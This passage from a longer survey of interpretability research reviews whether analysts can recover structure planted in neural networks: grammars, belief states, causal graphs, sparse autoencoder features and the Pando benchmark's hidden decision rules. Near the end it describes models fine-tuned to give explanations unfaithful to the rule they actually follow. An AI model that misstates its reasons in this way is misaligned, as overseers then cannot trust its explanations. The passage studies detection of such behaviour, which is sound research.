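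The analyst's choice of output matters even more, because the experimenters used Newton's law to calculate the forces for fine-tuning and for training probes. Anyone who had those labels could run symbolic regression on them and get the law without a neural network. These experiments can therefore show whether a model agrees with a known law, but the procedure couldn't discover an unknown one.

Internò and colleagues' most accurate formula has a similar limitation. From a model of turbulent gas, they recovered the relation between energy and pressure as E ≈ 1.48P, very close to the true E = 1.5P. But they had chosen energy as the quantity to look for, and pressure was one of the model's four inputs.

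Bao's search assumed much less. It looked for any polynomial of the activations that stayed constant during each recording but differed between recordings, and he used the true energy only afterwards to score the result. A simple pendulum has essentially one such quantity, so the search was unlikely to find the wrong one. A planet's orbit conserves both energy and angular momentum, so this kind of search could return a mixture of the two. Even for the pendulum, the result is a long polynomial in the network's coordinates that someone still has to recognize as energy.

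## Models trained on hidden grammars and causal graphs

A force or an energy can be calculated from the positions of a planet or a pendulum. Researchers have also generated training data from structure that is further removed from the model's input.

A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules for expanding symbols until only words remain. Take these three rules:

- S becomes A B or B A.
- A becomes 1 2 or 2.
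- B becomes 2 1 or 1.

Starting from S, the rules generate eight strings, including 1 2 1 (an A followed by a B) and 1 2 (a B followed by an A). A model trained on the strings gets only 1s and 2s as input. Recovering the grammar would mean finding out that A and B exist, what they can become, and which parts of a string came from which. This is hard because 1 2 is a single A in the first string and a B followed by an A in the second.

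A *hidden Markov process* moves at random between unobserved states and emits a symbol at each step. For example, a process might have two states and stay in its current state with probability 0.9. It emits a "1" with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.3 in the second, and otherwise emits a "0". Recovering the process would mean working out the number of states and these probabilities from a model trained on the 1s and 0s.

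A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Suppose rain raises a river one day later and sets off a landslide that blocks a road two days later. The graph has arrows from rain to the river and from rain to the road. It has no arrow from the river to the road, although a blocked road often follows a high river. An analyst would have to recover the two arrows and their delays without adding one from the river to the road.

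### Learnable, present or findable

Studies of these models make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the structure is learnable, meaning that a network can represent it and can learn to do so through training. The second is that the structure is present in a particular trained network. The third, which microscope AI depends on, is that the structure is findable, meaning that an analyst who didn't know it could have recovered it from the network.

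A model may not learn the structure planted in its training data. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers 16 random bits and trained them to output 16 more. Each output depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular inputs was odd or even, and the planted structure was the table of which inputs determined which outputs. Models made no visible progress for long stretches and then suddenly learned an output, in an order that varied with their random starting weights. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct inputs, the models learned the task almost at once, so the hard part was finding which inputs mattered. With 32 bits and a moderate number of inputs per output, models without this bias failed to learn the task.

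A network can also learn only part of a hidden structure. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a model on puzzles in which eight stones sit at the corners of a hidden cube and potions turn one stone into another along its edges. The model had to infer the effect of a potion it had not seen in that puzzle. Partway through training, it could restrict its answers to the eight stones and pick the right stone when it chose the correct half of the cube, but it chose between the halves no better than chance. Saha and colleagues inferred these stages from the model's answers, so their study does not show where the model stored what it had learned.

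### Grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) built grammars for *Physics of Language Models* with seven levels, from a single starting symbol down to the visible 1s, 2s and 3s. Each rule expands a symbol into two or three symbols on the next level, so a string can be up to 729 symbols long. The hardest grammars have only three symbols on each level below the start, so any short stretch could have come from many different symbols. Even someone who knew the rules might need half an hour to check one string.

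They trained transformers the same size as GPT-2 small on the strings alone. Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the models usually completed it without breaking the grammar's rules. Memorization can't explain this, because the hardest grammar allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings. Luck can't explain it either, because the allowed strings are a vanishingly small fraction of all strings of that length.

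Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to predict which hidden symbol each visible symbol came from at each level. The table gives the probes' percent accuracy on the hardest grammar. Level 6 is just above the visible symbols, and level 2 is just below the start symbol.

| Level | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with fixed attention | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
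| 5 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 2 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

The comparison with the untrained network is good evidence that the hidden symbols are present. The evidence is weakest at level 2, where the standard model leads by only 17 points. DeBERTa, which learns by filling in blanks instead of continuing a string, did worst of the trained models at the top levels. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it can usually fill a blank from the nearest 20 or so symbols and has little need for the larger structure.

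The probes in the table could combine activations from the whole string. At the end of a phrase, a stretch that came from one hidden symbol, a probe could read that symbol from the activations at that position or right next to it. The last symbol of a phrase also tended to attend to the last symbol of a neighbouring phrase, after the researchers subtracted the average attention for each distance.

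They take this as evidence that the model does something like dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining stored answers to smaller ones. For example, to parse 1 2 1 in the toy grammar, a program would record that 1 2 can be an A and that the final 1 can be a B, then combine the A and the B into an S. A transformer doing this at the final 1 would have to look back to where the A ended.

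A model could carry out such a program in exponentially many ways, and Allen-Zhu and Li don't claim to have identified the one their model uses. The model with fixed attention is also a problem for their interpretation. It always averages over windows of set lengths, so it can't single out the ends of phrases. Yet it learned the hardest grammar better than the standard GPT-2, and probes read the hidden symbols from it at least as well. Attention to phrase ends therefore isn't necessary for learning these grammars, though it may help a model that has it.

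*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, June 2026) gives a proof that explains why such networks can hold a grammar. It constructs a transformer by hand that predicts which words can come next and stores the hidden symbols where a linear probe could read them. The number of layers grows in proportion to the number of levels in the grammar. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of possible tree shapes and with the square of the number of rules, whereas memorizing every sentence would take exponentially many. The transformer's attention depends only on position, which is consistent with the success of the fixed-attention model.

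The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It applies only to grammars in which no symbol can contain itself and all expansions of a given symbol have the same length. The proof supports Allen-Zhu and Li's findings but doesn't cover their grammars, in which expansions of the same symbol can differ in length.

Neither study shows that an analyst could have found the grammar, because Allen-Zhu and Li's probes needed the correct hidden symbols as labels. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, come a little closer to showing this. In their artificial language, words fall into broad categories that always appear in the same order, and the subcategories determine which words go together. They compressed a model's vectors for the words of two broad categories to two dimensions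 without using labels. The vectors formed two clusters by training step 24,000, four by step 69,000 and eight by step 134,000, matching the planted categories at each level.

The researchers coloured the points using the answer key. Someone without it could presumably have counted the clusters, but would still have to work out which clusters follow which.

### Brackets and the limits of looking at one part

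Matching brackets also follow a context-free grammar, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A textbook parser tracks them with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears. Earlier researchers had found attention that resembled a stack, with the model attending to the last unmatched opening bracket.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether this is typical. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All the models predicted the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most didn't have stack-like attention. They also trained each design from 40 random starting points and measured how much the attention patterns differed on the same string. The average difference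 was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns.

Wen and colleagues prove why so many different attention patterns work. If the first layer labels every bracket with its type and depth, the main requirement for the second layer is that the contributions of each matched pair cancel. After "[()", the two round brackets cancel and only "[" remains, so the next closing bracket has to be "]". This works even if the second layer attends to every bracket equally, and networks restricted to uniform attention were more than 99% accurate. An analyst looking at the attention in such a network would see no sign of brackets being matched.

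Inspecting the weights piece by piece is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues prove that whichever single weight matrix an analyst inspects, two transformers that compute different things can have an identical one. As with exclusive-or, the analyst can't tell from the task which mechanism a model uses. They criticize methods that examine components in isolation, not attempts to reverse-engineer a whole circuit.

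The accuracy figures also overstate how well the models learned the grammar. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training, the models did much worse. Training them to ignore extra matched pairs improved their performance on long strings.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Someone who knows the rules of a hidden Markov process can't see its current state but can keep track of how likely each state is. These probabilities are called a *belief state*. In the two-state example, suppose the belief in the first state starts at 0.5 and a "1" appears. A "1" is more likely in the first state, so the belief rises:

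(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 ≈ 0.727

The process may then switch states before the next symbol, which moves the belief back towards the middle:

0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 ≈ 0.682

The probability that the next symbol is another "1" is therefore 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3, or about 0.641. The belief also depends on the order of the symbols. It is 0.404 after "1, 0" but 0.505 after "0, 1", because the latest symbol is better evidence about the current state than the earlier one.

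With three states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Every new symbol moves the point. For a three-state process called Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a transformer trained on symbols from this process. The researchers worked out the fractal from the rules of Mess3 and found that the model's activations, projected onto a particular plane, closely matched it. The match was better when the model's predictions were better.

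The fractal is much more detailed than the labels in most probing studies, so a close match is good evidence that the beliefs are present. How much the match adds beyond the model's good predictions depends on the process. In the two-state example, the probability of a "1" is always 0.3 + 0.5 × belief, so anyone could calculate the belief from the model's output. Beliefs contain more information than that output when two beliefs imply the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones.

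A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), examined how a transformer computes the beliefs. The exact update processes the symbols one at a time, but attention adds up contributions from all the earlier symbols at once. The researchers found that this addition takes place within the triangle of beliefs and produces a fractal that looks markedly different from the correct one. The correct fractal appears only in the final layer.

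Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which activations vary most, revealed both fractals. It needs no labels, so an analyst who had never heard of Mess3 could have seen the same shapes. But to interpret them, the analyst would have to suspect that the points represented beliefs and work backwards to the states and probabilities. Starting from the intermediate fractal would give the wrong answer.

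### Causal graphs

Attention assigns a weight to every pair of positions, so it looks like a causal graph, and in a one-layer network it can be one. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers sequences in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer with one attention head per cause can learn the graph in a reasonable number of steps, and that after training, the attention weights match the graph's arrows.

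The proof applies only to a training objective that Cheng and colleagues designed to tie each head to a different cause. With a simpler objective, several heads might learn the same cause and miss the others. The proof also assumes that each cause affects the outcome in its own distinct way. Under these conditions the graph can be learned and read, but a model trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next symbol, may store it differently.

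Attention is a poor guide to what a deeper network uses, because each layer mixes information between positions. By the fourth layer, the activations at the river's position may also contain information about rain. Heavy attention to that position could then mean that the model is using the information about rain, or that it is retrieving information that later layers ignore.

In *Transformer is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) inferred causes from how sensitive a model's predictions are to each input. They simulated groups of 10 to 100 variables that influence one another over time, with an average of three causes per variable, and trained transformers to predict the next values. They then used a gradient-based attribution method to score how strongly each past value affected each prediction. They averaged the size of these scores over many samples and, for each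 variable, took the few inputs with the highest averages as its causes.

With 10 variables and linear relationships, the recovered graphs contained every true arrow, and 91% of their arrows were correct, giving an F1 score of 0.95. With 25 or more variables and nonlinear relationships, the score fell to about 0.6, though none of the conventional methods did better. On the linear data, one conventional method was at least as accurate as the transformer. Attention scores contained little information about the graph in four-layer transformers but reflected it much more accurately in one-layer ones.

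Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to showing that hidden structure can be found, because the scoring does not use the true arrows. But the analyst relied on the average number of causes in the simulator to decide how many to keep, and on linear data, a number far from the truth made the results considerably worse.

The method also doesn't show how the model computes its predictions. Wang and colleagues got closely correlated results with only black-box access, by changing each input by one standard deviation and measuring how the predictions changed. Despite the paper's title, the result isn't specific to transformers. The proof covers any model that predicts well enough, and on two of three realistic benchmarks a simple two-layer network recovered the graph better than a transformer did. On medical data, the two-layer network scored 0.87 and the transformer 0.72, where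 guessing scores 0.5.

*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) uses sequences in which each symbol depends on the one a certain number of steps back. That number varies from sequence to sequence, so there is no single graph to recover. If A usually leads to B and B to A, for example, a dependence one step back can produce A B A B, and a dependence two steps back can produce A A B B. A model has to infer the number of steps from the sequence before it can predict the next symbol.

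The researchers built a three-layer transformer by hand for this task. Its first layer calculates how likely each observed step is under every possible delay, its second adds up this evidence, and its third copies the symbol from the best-supported delay. Trained transformers matched its performance and had similar attention patterns, while two-layer attention-only versions failed. This is evidence that the trained models learned the selection mechanism. The task also shows a risk of averaging attribution scores over many sequences, as Wang and colleagues do. The average would contain arrows for every delay, even though only one applies in each sequence.

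### When a graph read from predictions is causal

A good predictor uses anything that helps, whether or not it is a cause. Wang and colleagues prove that sensitivity picks out exactly the true causes if certain conditions hold. Their measure is

H = E[(∂ log p(effect | past) / ∂ cause)²]

This is the average squared change in the log-probability of the effect when one past value changes slightly and the rest of the past stays the same. Under their conditions, H is above zero for true causes and zero for everything else. In the example of the river and the road, yesterday's river level should have no effect on the prediction once the model knows how much it rained the day before. The proof needs four main assumptions:

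- *No misleading hidden causes.* If nobody recorded the rain, the model would use the river to predict the blocked road, and the graph would contain a false arrow.
- *No instant effects.* Every cause must act at least one time step before its effect. Daily data would break this rule if rain raised the river within hours.
- *A long enough window.* A model that saw only the previous day would miss the rain and rely on the river again.
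- *No exact cancellation.* A real influence must not be hidden because different effects happen to balance perfectly.

The model must also have learned the correct probabilities, but Wang and colleagues trained theirs to predict average values. Their version of the measure could therefore miss a cause that makes the outcome more variable without changing its average.

Adding ten hidden variables to the linear simulation broke the first assumption. The method still found every true arrow, but only 44% of the arrows it reported were real. Refining the transformer's graph with a conventional method designed for hidden causes gave much better results. Unlike experimenters who simulate their data, an analyst working with real measurements usually doesn't know whether a cause was left out. Accurate predictions don't show this either, because a model can predict the blocked road quite well from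 the river even when the data omit a cause.

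## Finding structure nobody told the analyst to look for

Probes can only test for things an analyst already has in mind, such as a square on a board, a force or a hidden symbol. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts probes with sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions from unlabelled data.

A search without labels can turn up something nobody expected, but somebody still has to recognize it.

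Structure is harder to find the less familiar it is. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) calls a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, someone studying news headlines knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks. Microscope AI would ideally also find concepts that nobody has a word for. These are harder to recognize, because researchers usually label an SAE direction by showing a language model some texts that activate it strongly and some that don't, then asking what the first group has in common. This presumably works best for concepts that people already write about.

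### Sparse autoencoders on board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of SAEs on game models in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used Li and colleagues' Othello model and a model of the same design trained on 16 million human chess games. For each model, they trained more than 500 SAEs on activations from the sixth layer, without giving the SAEs any information about the board.

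The researchers then wrote a catalogue of properties, such as "there is a knight on F3", and scored the SAEs in two ways:

- *Coverage* is the average F1 score of the directions that best detect each property.
- *Board reconstruction* measures how well the directions jointly describe a position. The researchers used 1,000 games to find directions that were at least 95% precise for a property. In another 1,000 games, they assumed that a property held whenever one of its directions was active, and compared the resulting boards with the real ones.

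Suppose a direction is active only when White has a pawn on E4 and a knight on F3. Its precision for the knight is 1, but if it is active in only 40 of the 100 positions with a knight on F3, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.4 / (1 + 0.4), or about 0.57. It would still be useful for reconstruction, because other directions could account for the remaining 60 positions.

These are the best scores for the contents of the squares:

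| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs captured most of the board, and their low scores on untrained models show that they were picking up something the models had learned. Coverage was much lower than reconstruction, mainly because many directions responded to combinations of pieces. An analyst reading the directions one by one would therefore often see parts of positions instead of single squares.

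Karvonen and colleagues excluded chess pieces still on their starting squares from the scores, because an SAE can predict these from how far the game has gone. An SAE trained on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.01 for reconstruction without those pieces and would have scored 0.52 with them.

The chess catalogue also included properties that matter for strategy. The table shows F1 scores for some of them:

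| Property | Linear probe | Best SAE direction | Best SAE direction in an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player to move could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork: one piece attacks several valuable ones | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin: a piece can't move without exposing its king | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

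The perfect score for being in check is less impressive than it looks, because chess notation marks checks with a plus sign. The SAEs and the probes both did badly on forks and pins, so the model may not represent these as directions. The SAEs failed most clearly at detecting whether a player could give check. The probe shows that this information was present in the model, yet the best SAE direction barely beat one from an untrained model. Even a direction that was always active would score 0.52 if the property held in 35% of positions.

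The results show that SAEs can separate out much of a board without labels, but not that an analyst could have recognized the board. Karvonen and colleagues used the true boards to interpret each direction, and they acknowledge that their catalogue depends on what researchers already know about the games. A structure missing from the catalogue would not have counted in the SAEs' scores.

One of their examples shows why recognition can be difficult. A direction in the chess model was active when there was a knight on E2 with Black to move, or on E7 with White to move. The two squares seem an odd pair until you consider whose turn it is. The researchers suggest that the direction represents an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back row, which fits the "mine" and "yours" representation in Othello. The SAE didn't have to be given the perspective of the player to move, but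 a person still had to recognize it in the results.

### Planting thousands of features

A board has a limited number of obvious properties, while a language model may represent millions of features that nobody has listed. To get a complete list of the true features at a larger scale, researchers have generated artificial activations directly instead of taking them from a network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation is a sum

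x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features are active at a time. The researchers gave each SAE 3,200 directions and set it to use 20 at once, so it had the right size and sparsity from the start. They then measured the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the closest SAE direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

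When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of these designs matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. It uses exactly 20 directions for every input, whereas the number can vary between inputs in the other designs.

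In a more realistic version, some features were active about once in 16 samples and others about once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features.

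*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is larger and is designed to imitate more of what happens in language models. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the features form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, just as a golden retriever must be a dog. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 directions, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer directions than there are features to find. At most a quarter of the planted features can then have their own direction.

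Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared when each direction an SAE had learned was active with when its closest planted feature was active. The best SAE design had an average F1 score of about 0.88, while supervised probes scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The SAE score is an average over the learned directions, so it doesn't count planted features that the SAE missed.

Another design reconstructed the activations best but matched the planted features poorly. It chooses directions one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, it reconstructed the activations better but recovered the planted features less well. It apparently used accidental overlaps between features to rebuild the activations.

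In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (September 2026), Plascencia tested what happens when one feature never occurs without another. Theory suggested that an SAE might merge such a pair into a single direction. Plascencia planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, varied the share of features in such pairs, and trained 200 SAEs under a protocol fixed in advance. None of the SAEs recovered all the features or merged a pair. Recovering every feature is a strict test, but even in the best setting, only 3.6% of features had their own direction with a similarity of at least 0.95.

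The SAEs still reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but this means little. The reported densities show that the SAEs used an average of 75 to 123 directions at once, although the space has only 64 dimensions and at most about 8 planted features were typically active. With that many directions, an SAE can rebuild nearly any activation, even if the directions are meaningless.

Training for twice as long made no real difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. A faster training method also produced no full recoveries or merges in 3,300 further runs, though a third of those SAEs had only 128 directions, so they couldn't have recovered all 256 features. All the runs used the oldest common SAE design, which newer designs were meant to improve on.

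| Test | Planted features | Dimensions | Typically active at once | SAE directions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks*, unequal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 3,200 | 7–9% recovered by three designs, 43% by TopK |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 4,096 | F1 of about 0.88 for the best design's directions |
| Plascencia's main runs | 256 | 64 | 4–8 | 256 or 512 | At most 3.6% matched in any setting |

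The results use different measures, so they can't be ranked directly. SynthSAEBench is also easier in some respects, because it has far fewer active features per dimension and even its rarest features are active about once in 2,000 samples. Recovery rates in tests like this depend heavily on how researchers generate the activations.

### How well random directions do

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures by restricting what an SAE could learn. In one version, they fixed its directions at random values, drawn to match the overall spread of the model's activations, and trained only the part that determines when each direction is active. In another, the directions could change during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

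The table compares these with an ordinary SAE on a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The second measure is how well a classifier can detect a concept from a single SAE direction; guessing would score about 0.5. The third tests whether editing an SAE's features can change one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions near random | Directions fixed at random |
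|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Automatically generated labels also predicted when directions were active nearly as well for the near-random version (a score of 0.88) as for the ordinary SAE (0.90). With 73,728 directions to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. The baseline that came closest on detecting concepts was much worse at editing facts. Across 30 comparisons in two models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at detecting concepts in 21 and at editing facts in 20.

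The near-random version can learn more than its name suggests, because a direction that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, tightening the limit to 0.95, which lowers the maximum from 0.6 to about 0.31, reduced the scores only to 0.64 for detecting concepts and 0.68 for editing facts. These measures therefore provide little evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

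Planted features can show which measures to trust. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's activations and checked whether standard scores rose with the SAEs' true quality. One score, which measures how well deleting selected directions removes a bias from a classifier, tended to be higher for worse SAEs when many directions were deleted. On a real language model, this score and a related one fell during SAE training when 500 directions were deleted, as if an untrained SAE were better. The most reliable measure used classifiers for 113 tasks, but it still separated variants of the same SAE design poorly.

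Chanin couldn't check the automatic labels this way, because the planted directions were random and had no meaning for a language model to describe. Artificial activations can test whether an SAE finds the right directions, but not whether anyone would recognize them.

### Do planted features resemble real ones?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they occur together, or whether all of them are linear directions. They also warn that real networks may contain kinds of structure that researchers haven't thought to imitate. They therefore present SynthSAEBench as a minimum test. It gives SAEs the kind of features they were designed to find, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model.

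This argument works only if the artificial features are no harder to find than real ones in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues assume that more realistic activations would only make recovery harder, but their test packs 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. If real features are less crowded, failure in it is weak evidence about language models. Success may not carry over either. TopK's large advantage on artificial activations disappeared on a real model, where restricted versions of it did nearly as well as the ordinary one.

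SynthSAEBench has better support, because several of its results match what researchers had found in language models. For example, the SAE design that was best at recovering planted features also does well on standard tests with language models, despite its relatively poor reconstruction. This supports using the benchmark to compare designs, but an SAE with an F1 score of 0.88 on planted features might not do equally well on real ones.

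Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's activations are sums of a few features from a fixed set, and prove that under certain conditions a good small dictionary contains the most common features in its training data. A larger dictionary should keep those and add rarer ones. Under this theory, we should expect a small SAE to miss most of the planted features, so missing them doesn't show that its directions are meaningless.

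They tested the prediction on two large models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions also appeared in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 directions. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. This is good evidence that SAEs pick up something stable, but two SAEs can learn the same features without those being the model's features. The theory also assumes that training finds a nearly optimal dictionary with a suitable sparsity, but Plascencia's SAEs used far too many directions at once.

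How repeatable the features are also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the larger run's, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million, 29% did. Two analysts whose SAEs look equally good by standard measures could therefore get quite different lists of features.

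If SAEs do find common features first, they are less useful for discovery, because people often already know about those features. An unexpected finding may depend on something that rarely appears in the data.

### Finding concepts and using them

SAEs have done badly in several comparisons with simpler methods. In one study of 113 tasks, classifiers that used SAE features were no better than those that used the original activations. In another, prompting a model to mention a concept worked better than increasing the matching SAE feature. The position paper points out that these tasks all begin with a concept somebody has already chosen. A probe has an advantage on such tasks because an SAE loses some information when it compresses the activations.

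When nobody knows what to look for, the task is instead to produce a list of candidates. In one study, researchers trained an SAE on texts such as news headlines, selected the features that predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

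The position paper's strongest point is that researchers can check such a finding without relying on the SAE again. If someone proposes that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label headlines for that topic and count the clicks. An unreliable feature then wastes some effort but needn't lead to a false conclusion.

This protects precision, but as with the patient records in *Glyph*, nobody knows how much the SAE missed. Repeating the main study with near-random directions would at least show how much of the success depends on the features the SAE learned.

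The board-game results are consistent with the position paper's distinction. Probes are the better tool for someone who knows the rules of Othello, but an SAE that captures most of the board could be valuable to someone who doesn't, if they can make sense of it.

### Withholding part of the answer

Experimenters could measure discovery directly by planting several structures in one model, telling the analyst about only some of them, and scoring the two groups separately. Suppose they train a model on an invented board game with twelve unusual rules and describe six to the analyst. If the analyst recovers five of those six but only one of the others, the method is mainly good for confirmation, whereas recovering five of the six and four of the others would show that the method can also discover rules.

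The usual precautions apply: the experimenters should confirm that the model learned each rule, and other analysts should try with only black-box access. The comparison would also need some safeguards of its own:

1. Use several analysts and vary which rules each one is told, so that the withheld rules aren't simply harder.
2. Include rules that appear rarely in the data as well as common ones, and balance them between the two groups.
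3. Tell the analysts about a few rules that aren't in the model, to see how often they "confirm" something false.
4. Require a description that predicts what happens in new positions, so that finding an unexplained direction doesn't count as discovering a rule.

If the method uses an SAE, the experimenters also have to withhold the rules from whoever labels its directions, since training the SAE without labels doesn't make the whole analysis blind.

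None of the studies described so far used this design. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs without labels, but used the full catalogue to interpret every direction. Chanin came closest by scoring two groups of planted features separately: the 4,096 most common, which an SAE of that size could be expected to learn, and the remaining 12,288. But this division depends on the SAE's capacity, not on what an analyst knows, and the second group served mostly as a control that the SAE was not expected to learn.

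The MetaOthello models would be a convenient place to start. Experimenters could take a model trained on both standard Othello and NoMidFlip, tell an analyst only about the standard game, and see whether the analyst discovers that the model has learned a second set of rules.

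## Hidden decision rules trained into language models

If experimenters draw a planted rule at random, neither the analyst nor the tool can have information about it beforehand. For example, a model might recommend white cars with front-wheel drive and reject black ones. The opposite rule would have been just as likely, so common sense doesn't help in guessing the answer.

Zhong and colleagues used hidden decision rules in *Pando*, a benchmark of 720 fine-tuned models that they released in April 2026. It tests whether a white-box tool finds anything that an analyst couldn't learn by asking the model.

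### Building and testing the models

Each model makes one kind of decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Ten labelled fields describe every case. Five have two possible values, such as leather or cloth seats, and five are numbers, such as the price.

The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. A tree of depth 3 asks a yes-or-no question about each of three fields, which sorts cases into eight groups, called leaves. Each leaf has a randomly chosen answer, and the rule as a whole must say yes to between 40% and 60% of cases. (The rule about oversight, logging and risk in earlier examples is only an illustration and would say yes too rarely.)

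Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 cases per rule. They trained 20 models for every combination of decision, depth and one of three conditions:

- *No explanation:* the model learns only to answer yes or no.
- *Faithful explanation:* it also learns to give the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
- *Unfaithful explanation:* it still answers by the true rule, but learns to give reasons from a second tree that uses entirely different fields.

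The analyst, GPT-5.1, receives a model's answers to ten random cases, usually with one tool's output on the same ten, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other cases, and the score is the share of the model's answers it predicts correctly. Half of the 100 cases are yes and half are no, so guessing scores about 50%. A separate F1 score measures whether the rule names the right fields.

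### Why ten answers can't settle the rule

There are 120 ways to choose three fields out of ten, so specifying one takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. If the eight leaves are equally common, the balance requirement means exactly four must be labeled yes. That allows 70 arrangements, or another 6.1 bits. The total is 13 bits, but ten yes-or-no answers supply at most 10.

There are 8,400 possible trees but only 1,024 sets of answers, so about eight trees fit each set on average. This count even assumes the analyst knows where the tree splits each number, such as the price at which a car becomes too expensive. An analyst who names the exact rule every time must therefore be getting information from a source other than these answers.

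### The black-box confounder

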